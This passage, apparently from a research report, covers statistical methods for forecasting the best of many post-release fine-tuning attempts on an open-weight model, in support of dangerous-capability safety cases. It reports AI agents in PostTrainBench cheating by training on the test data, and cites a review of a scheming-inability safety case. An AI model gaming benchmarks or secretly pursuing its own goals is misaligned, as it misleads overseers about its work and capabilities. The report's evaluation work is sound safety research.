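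The size of the correlation affects how much of the best public result an attacker could use. If scores on two tests are jointly normal with correlation r, a model that scores 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the first, as the best of 1,000 typically would, will on average score 3.2r standard deviations above the mean on the second. That is 2.6 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.6 for 0.18. Another model may still excel at the second test, but people would have to find it. The drop is the same kind of shrinkage as when a lucky seed's score falls on fresh questions, but here the benchmark may also measure the wrong skill.

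Many attempts failed for reasons unrelated to what the model could do. More than half of the submitted software packages did not build, about 30% of submissions could not answer every question in time, and about 10% ran out of memory. The organizers spent considerable effort repairing entries so they could score them. An attacker without a deadline could fix such faults, so determined actors would probably fail less often than contest entrants.

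### AI agents as separate actors

Public models and contest entries leave out most unsuccessful attempts. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) recorded all of them by giving the fine-tuning job to AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them write code, run experiments and search the web. Each agent had ten hours on one processor to improve a small base model on one benchmark, and it chose its own data and method. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming, writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct commands for other software).

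In the results from March 2026, the base models had a weighted average score of 7.5% before further training. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it to 23.2%, while the models' official fine-tuned versions scored 51.1%. On one narrow test, however, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had trained a general assistant, while the agent only had to improve one benchmark. An actor who wants one dangerous skill would have a similarly narrow goal.

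The 89% warrants some caution because Rank and colleagues found that the same agent had trained three of the four base models on the function-calling test data. When their automatic judge caught a run cheating, they gave it the base model's score, but they note that the judge can make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs.

Ten of the agents ran three times, so we can separate variation between runs from variation between agents. The overall score had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between runs of the same agent. After subtracting the part due to that noise, the standard deviation between agents was about 2.3 points. Across all 22 agents, including weak ones that barely improved on the base models, the standard deviation was 5.2 points. The best agent scored 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the 22. The best of 22 draws from a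 normal distribution would be about 1.9 above, so there is no sign of a heavy upper tail.

The overall score averages many runs, which cancels out much of the random variation between them. Runs by the same agent differed far more on a single skill. On school mathematics, the typical standard deviation was 13 points between runs of the same agent and 9 points between the agents' averages. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a mean of 30.8% and a standard deviation of 50.8 points. Two runs at the base models' 1.5% and one at 89% would give nearly the same figures.

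These differences are much larger than those between random seeds in the previous section, because an agent that starts again doesn't repeat its recipe. It finds new data, makes new mistakes and may run out of time. Variation within an actor can therefore include a lot of variation between recipes, so five fresh starts by one team are more informative than five seeds of one recipe.

This variety was limited, since every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only agents based on Claude used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. *TrainExplorer* (2026) calls this "strategy lock-in". In its tests, the agent software Claude Code switched to a different training strategy in only 9.5% of cases, compared with 37.5% for a system that first listed options from about 300 research papers. If all the agents avoid the same promising method, they may not find it even in a thousand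 more runs.

### The distribution moves after release

Newer results on PostTrainBench are much higher. *TrainExplorer* reports 36.2% for an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.9% for one based on Claude Opus 4.8. The paper's own system reached 39.0% with GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7% in ordinary agent software. The base models, the seven benchmarks and the time limit were the same as in March, so all of the improvement came from better ways of training the same base models.

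A normal distribution fitted to the March scores of the 22 agents gives a single attempt about one chance in 700,000 of reaching 39.0%. The later agents came from a higher-scoring distribution and were not lucky draws from the March one. A developer's tests before release measure what fine-tuning can do with the tools available at the time, but people can go on fine-tuning an open model for years.

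Better tools can also make actors more alike. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) compares a structured search for training recipes with the ordinary PostTrainBench setup when training one model for several subjects at once. Changing the language model behind the agent moved the average score by 25.6 points in the ordinary setup and by 5.3 points with the structured search, which also gave the highest scores. If such tools spread, weak actors will catch up with strong ones. The typical attempt would then become more dangerous, and the best attempt from a large crowd might exceed it by less.

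Scores from different versions of PostTrainBench are not comparable. Version 1.2, which *RSI-Prime* (2026) uses, has six benchmarks. It no longer includes function calling, which had the largest gains and much of the cheating. Overlap between training and test data remains a problem, and *RSI-Prime* reports it for its own results on a programming test.

### What selection hides about the tail

None of these populations is a random sample of serious attempts at one skill. For each family, Kahana and colleagues aimed to test 400 full fine-tunes and 400 adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They chose three quarters of each group for popularity and the rest at random. Many models then dropped out of the study because they failed to download or run. Unpopular models are therefore underrepresented, although the study's main finding is that the best models are often unpopular.

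Uploading is also a selection step. People tend to post the run that worked, so one public model may be the best of ten private ones, which would make the true number of attempts ten times what it seems. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million on the site. This cutoff would also exclude a dangerous model shared among a few people.

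The actors' aims matter even more. Most of the 617 Llama models were probably not attempts to improve mathematical performance. If only 30 of them were, 96.0% is the best of 30 such attempts, and 617 might have produced a higher score. That score is also close to the cap of 100%, so the benchmark scores couldn't have a long upper tail even if the underlying skill did.

Neither Kahana and colleagues nor Rank and colleagues fitted an extreme-value distribution to their scores. Their summaries are consistent with a light or bounded upper tail for general ability, but don't rule out a heavy one for a particular skill. Even with every score, a fit to the top tenth of the Llama family would use about 62 models. If the shape parameter ξ were near zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.25 to 0.25. That range allows both a ceiling not far above the best known model and a best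 score that keeps rising as a power of the number of attempts.

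## How can an evaluator fit a model from a few runs?

Kahana and colleagues could test hundreds of derivatives per model family because other people had already trained them. Before a release, a developer has only its own runs, perhaps five or ten, which is too few to show the shape of the upper tail. The evaluator has to get that shape from assumptions or other data.

### Why a direct fit to the tail fails

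The most direct method is to fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above a cut-off. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, worked out how accurately this estimates the shape parameter ξ in large samples:

standard error of ξ ≈ (1 + ξ) / √(number of scores above the cut-off)

With ten scores above the cut-off and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is 0.32, so a 95% interval extends about 0.62 on either side of the estimate. In the earlier example, one attempt in five scores above 50, σ is 4 points and outsiders make 500 attempts. If ξ could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 0.62, the score that one attempt in 500 exceeds could be anywhere from 56 to 156. The developer would need about 50 runs to get ten scores above the cut-off. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 100 such scores, or about 500 runs, as many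 as the outsiders make.

With few runs, an evaluator can lower the cut-off to include more scores, but the generalized Pareto formula may not hold that far down, which would bias the estimate. The standard error applies only if ξ is above −0.5. If ξ is below −1, the fit fails, because the likelihood of the data keeps rising as the assumed ceiling moves closer to the highest observed score. A noiseless hyperparameter search in which only one setting matters has ξ below −1.

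Drees and colleagues also give simple formulas for ξ and σ that work about as well as the full fit in large samples when the true ξ is zero. The formulas give a ξ of −3.3 for the five scores used earlier (22, 35, 41, 50 and 58), with the lowest as the cut-off, and a ceiling of about 35, which three of the five runs exceeded.

Hydrologists generally trust a record of n years only for levels that recur at least once in n years (Hosking and Wallis, *Regional Frequency Analysis*, 1997). By that rule, five runs support an estimate of the score that one attempt in five exceeds. The software package evalstats is stricter and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, 2026).

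### Planning the runs and building the model

An evaluator can learn more from a few runs by modeling why they differ. This works best with a graded score, such as the share of an attack's steps that the model completes, because a yes-or-no score can't show differences between runs that all fail. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) shows how to calculate averages and uncertainty intervals for results with several levels of partial credit. The evaluator should choose the scale, such as percentage or logit, before seeing any results.

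The runs should cover different recipes before repeating any with new seeds, since results usually vary more between recipes than between seeds. Runs by outside teams are probably worth more than extra runs by the developer, because colleagues tend to share datasets and overlook the same methods. Each team should tune its recipe on one set of tasks, and the evaluator should score the finished models on another. *Don't Pass@k* recommends drawing samples until the uncertainty interval is narrow enough. Here, sampling can stop once measurement error is small compared with the differences between runs.

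The next step is a hierarchical model, which estimates the variation between recipes separately from the variation within each one:

score = overall average + recipe effect + seed effect

In the simplest version, both effects follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and standard deviations of τ (tau) for recipes and s for seeds. If several teams take part, the model needs a team effect too. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses the same kind of model to estimate an AI system's accuracy for small groups of people. Its formula moves each group's average towards the overall average, and further when the group's data are noisy. Applying this formula to recipes corrects for some of the luck in the best recipe's score.

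The evaluator then simulates the release thousands of times. Each simulation draws plausible values for the overall average, τ and s, uses them to generate m attempts, and records the highest score. The share of simulations in which the highest score reaches the capability threshold is the estimated probability that someone will succeed. The evaluator should repeat this with different values of m, different tail shapes, and different amounts of copying between actors.

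In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested a hierarchical model on repeated sampling. They assumed that tasks' success rates come from a mixture of one to four Beta distributions. They used five samples per task to forecast results for 60 samples, such as the chance that all 60 succeed, and compared the forecasts with estimates from 80 recorded samples per task. On two collections of competition mathematics problems, the model's average errors were 4.8 and 6.6 percentage points, compared with 12.9 and 14.8 points when they used each task's observed success rate directly. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 points with the model and 13.7 points with the observed rates.

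The number of tasks probably explains part of the statistical model's greater accuracy on the science questions, though Tironi and colleagues note that the AI models and the difficulty also differed. On one mathematics test with 30 tasks, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, but they contained the reference value for all 20 AI models.

Tironi and colleagues also applied their method to prompts, giving each wording its own success rate. They used 300 graded answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to estimate how scores vary across prompts. The average error was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for a similar method. An evaluator could treat fine-tuning attempts the same way, but the study varied only prompts. Four or eight fine-tuning recipes would also leave much more uncertainty than 30 tasks.

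### An example with eight runs

Suppose a developer tries four recipes with two seeds each. The capability threshold is 70%, and the developer expects 500 serious attempts after release.

| Recipe | First seed | Second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| B | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| C | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| D | 47% | 49% | 48% |

The two seeds differ by 2 points for every recipe, which gives a seed variance of 2 and an s of 1.4 points. By Jordan's formula, measurement noise alone would produce that much variation on a test of about 1,100 two-choice questions, so the seeds may not really differ.

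The four recipe averages have a variance of 32.7. Each average is over two seeds, so seed noise contributes half the seed variance of 2, or 1. This leaves a variance of 31.7 between recipes, and τ is its square root, 5.6 points. A single attempt with a new recipe and a new seed has a variance of 31.7 + 2 = 33.7, or a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

The expected best of 500 draws from a normal distribution is 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer considers only seed variation around its best recipe, it will predict a best score of 61 + 3.04 × 1.4, or 65.3%, and put the chance of anyone reaching 70% at less than one in a million. If 500 actors each choose their own recipe, and those recipes vary as much as the developer's four, the expected best score is 55 + 3.04 × 5.8, or 72.6%, and the chance that at least one attempt reaches 70% is 91%.

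The 91% was calculated as if τ were known, but the estimate of τ comes from only four recipes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points. At the lower end, the expected best is 65% and the chance of reaching the threshold is 0.2%. At the upper end, the expected best is 120%, which is impossible.

Forecasts made on the logit scale cannot exceed 100%. On that scale, the same calculation gives a best score of about 71%, with a range from 65% to 94% due to uncertainty in the recipe spread. The 70% threshold is inside that range, so the eight runs do not show whether the model is safe to release.

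To give a single probability, an evaluator has to average over this uncertainty. With a standard prior that favors no particular average or spread, the chance that the best of 500 reaches 70% is about 72% on the original scale. This is lower than 91% because the spread might be small, and a small spread would affect all 500 attempts.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Except where stated, the 500 attempts are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points.

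| Assumption | Expected best | Chance that the best reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 73% | 91% |
| 50 attempts | 68% | 22% |
| 5,000 attempts | 76% | over 99.9% |
| Actors copy recipes in groups of ten | 70% | 45% |
| Logit scale | 71% | 79% |
| Uniform distribution (ξ = −1) | 65% | 0% |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom (ξ = 0.2) | 82% | 99% |

The last two rows have the same mean and standard deviation as the first, and eight runs are too few to tell the three distributions apart. The choice of tail changes the expected best by 17 points, while multiplying the number of attempts by 100 changes it by 8.

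The developer could have used its runs better by trying a new recipe in each one. If every actor chooses a separate recipe, the forecast depends on the total spread, and a second seed of the same recipe adds little information about that spread. The table shows how the range of forecasts would narrow if each run used a new recipe and the scores again had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The table includes only the uncertainty in the spread.

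| Design | 95% interval for the spread of single attempts | Expected best of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 recipes, 2 seeds each | 3.4 to 21 points | 65% to 120% |
| 8 recipes, 1 seed each | 3.8 to 12 points | 67% to 91% |
| 20 recipes, 1 seed each | 4.4 to 8.5 points | 68% to 81% |
| 30 recipes, 1 seed each | 4.6 to 7.8 points | 69% to 79% |

Even 30 recipes would not be enough to tell whether the best attempt reaches 70%. A few repeated seeds still help check how much of the spread is noise, and they matter more if the developer expects many people to copy one recipe.

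Failed runs can also distort the forecast. Suppose the developer had tried a fifth recipe that went wrong and scored 2%. On the logit scale, this failure would raise the expected best from 71% to 99%, because a very bad result widens the fitted spread and so makes very good results more likely under the model. Hosking and Wallis warn of a similar problem in hydrology, where taking logarithms can turn unusually low values into outliers that distort the estimated upper tail. The evaluator should estimate the failure rate separately, fit the spread to the runs that worked, and reduce m accordingly.

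### Testing the method on known results

Before relying on such a forecast, the evaluator can test the procedure on a set of models whose best score is known. It could draw eight of the 617 public Llama derivatives at random, forecast the best score among the other 609, and repeat this thousands of times. If the 90% intervals contain the true best score much less than 90% of the time, the procedure is overconfident.

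The test is weaker than its thousands of repetitions suggest, because the best of the rest is the same model in nearly all of them. The four families in Kahana and colleagues' study provide only four largely separate tests, or somewhat more if the evaluator looks at each subject on its own. Results from PostTrainBench would add a test with several runs by each of ten AI agents.

Hosking and Wallis recommend comparing methods on simulated data, because the true distribution is then known. They also advise breaking the method's assumptions in plausible ways, such as using a heavier tail or correlated results. An evaluator could simulate groups of actors who share a dataset, or a rare recipe that scores far above the rest, and check how far off the forecast is.

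### Learning the tail from many small runs

A developer that can do only eight runs on a large model may be able to fine-tune a small one 1,000 times. The top tenth of the small model's scores would come from 100 runs, enough to estimate ξ with a standard error of about 0.1. The developer would then need the runs on the large model only to estimate the average and the spread.

Knowing ξ makes the estimates much more precise. With ten scores above the cut-off and ξ known to be zero, the standard error of σ is 32% of σ. In the example at the start of this section, the 95% range for the score that one attempt in 500 exceeds would shrink from 56–156 to about 57–80.

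Norwegian flood guidance fixes the shape parameter ξ at zero for any river with fewer than 50 years of data, according to *Bayesian regional flood frequency analysis for large catchments* (2018). *Fast Automatic Smoothing for Generalized Additive Models* (2018) calls fixing this parameter "a pragmatic choice", because it is hard to estimate from limited data.

But a fixed ξ can be wrong. Hosking and Wallis simulated 30-year flood records with a true ξ of about 0.12. When they estimated ξ from each record separately, the typical error in the one-in-1,000-year flood level was 57%. Fixing ξ at zero reduced that error to 26%, but the estimates were 22% too low on average. A safety evaluator might still prefer to estimate ξ, despite the larger typical error, because consistently underestimating a model's capabilities is dangerous.

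The main objection to using small models is that their tails may differ from those of large models, as Lourie and colleagues found when they trained language models of different sizes. A small model may also be unable to do any of the dangerous task, in which case all 1,000 runs score near zero. If one team makes all the small runs, the results show how seeds and settings affect the score but not what outsiders could achieve with other data.

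### Pooling models as hydrologists pool rivers

Hydrologists often have short records from many rivers. Hosking and Wallis describe a method that assumes similar sites have the same distribution of flood levels apart from a scale factor. The analyst divides each site's flood levels by their average, fits one shared curve to the combined data, and multiplies that curve by a site's average to get the forecast for that site.

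The test used simulated groups of 15 sites with 30 years of data each. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the true level. In the last column, the shared-curve assumption is wrong, and even after scaling, the one-in-1,000-year level is 88% higher at one end of the group than at the other.

| Level | One site alone | Pooled, same curve | Pooled, different curves |
|---|---|---|---|
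| One year in 10 | 12% | 9% | 10% |
| One year in 100 | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| One year in 1,000 | 57% | 15% | 23% |

Pooling helps most with the rarest levels. It was considerably more accurate than using a single site even when the sites differed, their floods were correlated and the analyst fitted the wrong type of distribution. Adding sites beyond about 20 often helped little.

For fine-tuning, each base model would correspond to a river and each run to a year. A developer with five runs on each of 15 earlier models could combine all 75 to estimate the shape of the tail. Logit scores can be negative, so dividing them by their average would not work. For such data, Hosking and Wallis suggest estimating the average and spread separately for each site and using a common shape for all of them. They also recommend grouping sites by characteristics that affect floods, such as altitude and soil,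 instead of by location. The equivalents for AI models might be size, training data and the amount of fine-tuning before release.

An evaluator can also pool data across tasks. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that uses prior knowledge about how AI models perform across tasks to make estimates more stable for tasks with few questions.

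Pooling can mislead if the model or task of interest is unlike the others. In the study by Kahana and colleagues, pooling the two Qwen families and the Llama family would have suggested that the best derivative beats the popular version by about 2 points, but the gap for Mistral-7B was 14 points. A dangerous skill may be just as unusual, particularly if the developer removed the relevant documents from the training data and outsiders can put them back.

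Hosking and Wallis (1993), in *Some statistics useful in regional frequency analysis*, offer statistics for spotting an unusual site and for testing whether a group of sites belongs together. But their later simulations show that differences in distribution shape alone are hard to detect, even with 30 years of data per site. They consider this a minor problem for floods, because sites that differ in shape usually differ in spread too. With only five runs per model, an evaluator would probably miss differences in both shape and spread.

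### Using a prior for ξ

A third option is a prior distribution that makes extreme values of ξ unlikely without ruling them out. Hydrologists often use one that Martins and Stedinger proposed in 2000. In this report's notation, it keeps ξ between −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

This prior strongly affects estimates from small samples. By the formula of Drees and colleagues, matching its precision from data alone would take about 67 scores above the cut-off if ξ were near zero. With only ten such scores, the data get about 13% of the weight in the combined estimate. Bousquet and Keller (2017), in *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values*, build each prior to be worth a stated number of imaginary observations, which makes the strength of the assumption easy to see. They also warn that when data are scarce, Bayesian intervals for ξ can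 include both negative and positive values, so the analyst cannot tell which type of tail the distribution has.

Priors for rainfall rest on a lot of evidence. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (Britto and Bean, 2026) cites a study of 15,137 rainfall records from around the world. Estimates of ξ made separately for each record ranged from −0.59 to 0.76, but much of that variation came from the limited length of the records. After correcting for this, the study concluded that nearly all the true values lie between 0 and 0.23.

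To model the weight of snow on the ground, Britto and Bean extended the prior's range down to −0.1. Where snow builds up all winter, the load combines many storms, which evens out the extremes. A benchmark that averages many skills may likewise have a lighter tail than any single skill, so a prior suited to one might not suit the other. *Approximate Bayesian inference for analysis of spatio-temporal flood frequency data* (2019) found the Martins and Stedinger prior "slightly too informative" even for its flood data and used a wider one.

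Fine-tuning has nothing comparable to those 15,137 records. An evaluator could argue for a prior centered at or below zero, because random search has a bounded tail before noise and the public results show no sign of a heavy one, though those results come mostly from general skills and ordinary users. With so little data, the choice of prior could determine the forecast, so the evaluator should show it under several priors.

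### What to report in an inability claim

The claim that a model cannot do something dangerous usually sounds absolute. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case template treats each claim as true or false, and suggest that future safety cases give each claim a probability and carry it through the argument. But they warn against linking test results to a numerical limit on overall risk, because that would suggest more rigor than current methods have.

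Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty when they reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they left numerical estimates of the strength of the evidence out of their main findings because the inputs were too subjective. They still criticized Google DeepMind for accepting the remaining risks without quantifying them or explaining why they were acceptable.

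A forecast of the best attempt is open to the same criticism if the developer reports only one number. It is more useful if the developer also reports the assumptions behind it and how much the forecast changes under different assumptions. The table shows one way to do this for the eight-run example.

| What to report | Eight-run example |
|---|---|
| Assumed number of serious attempts | 500, with 50 and 5,000 as alternatives |
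| Chance that the best attempt reaches the threshold | About 72%, but anywhere from under 1% to near certainty depending on the spread between recipes |
| Safety margin | Best run 8 points below the threshold; expected best attempt 10.6 points above the best run |
| Trigger for a new estimate | More than 500 serious attempts, or a score above 73% among the first 50 |

These figures do not support an inability claim. If the spread really were 5.8 points, the average recipe would have to score below 48.5%, instead of 55%, to bring the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts below 5%. Goemans and colleagues recommend "sufficiently conservative" thresholds, and a margin calculated this way would give those thresholds a numerical basis, though it would depend on the assumed spread and tail.

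Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case remains valid, and that the case state what observations would invalidate it. For an open-weight model, the case could expire when the number of serious attempts exceeds m, the number it assumed. Better fine-tuning methods could make it out of date sooner, as happened with the March 2026 results from PostTrainBench.

The developer can also compare its forecast with public results as they appear. Under the eight-run model, the best of the first 50 attempts has a 5% chance of exceeding 73%. A higher score would suggest that outsiders have better or more varied recipes than the developer assumed. This comparison would miss secret attempts, so the lack of a high public score is only weak evidence that the forecast was right.

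Goemans and colleagues want every safety case to include a procedure for revising it and another for taking the system offline in an emergency. A developer can't take a model offline once its weights are public, so they say that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight. A new estimate after release can still help the developer warn those who would have to defend against an attack, and decide whether to release the next model. But the estimate used to decide on the release has to cover all the attempts people will make afterwards, including those using methods not yet invented.
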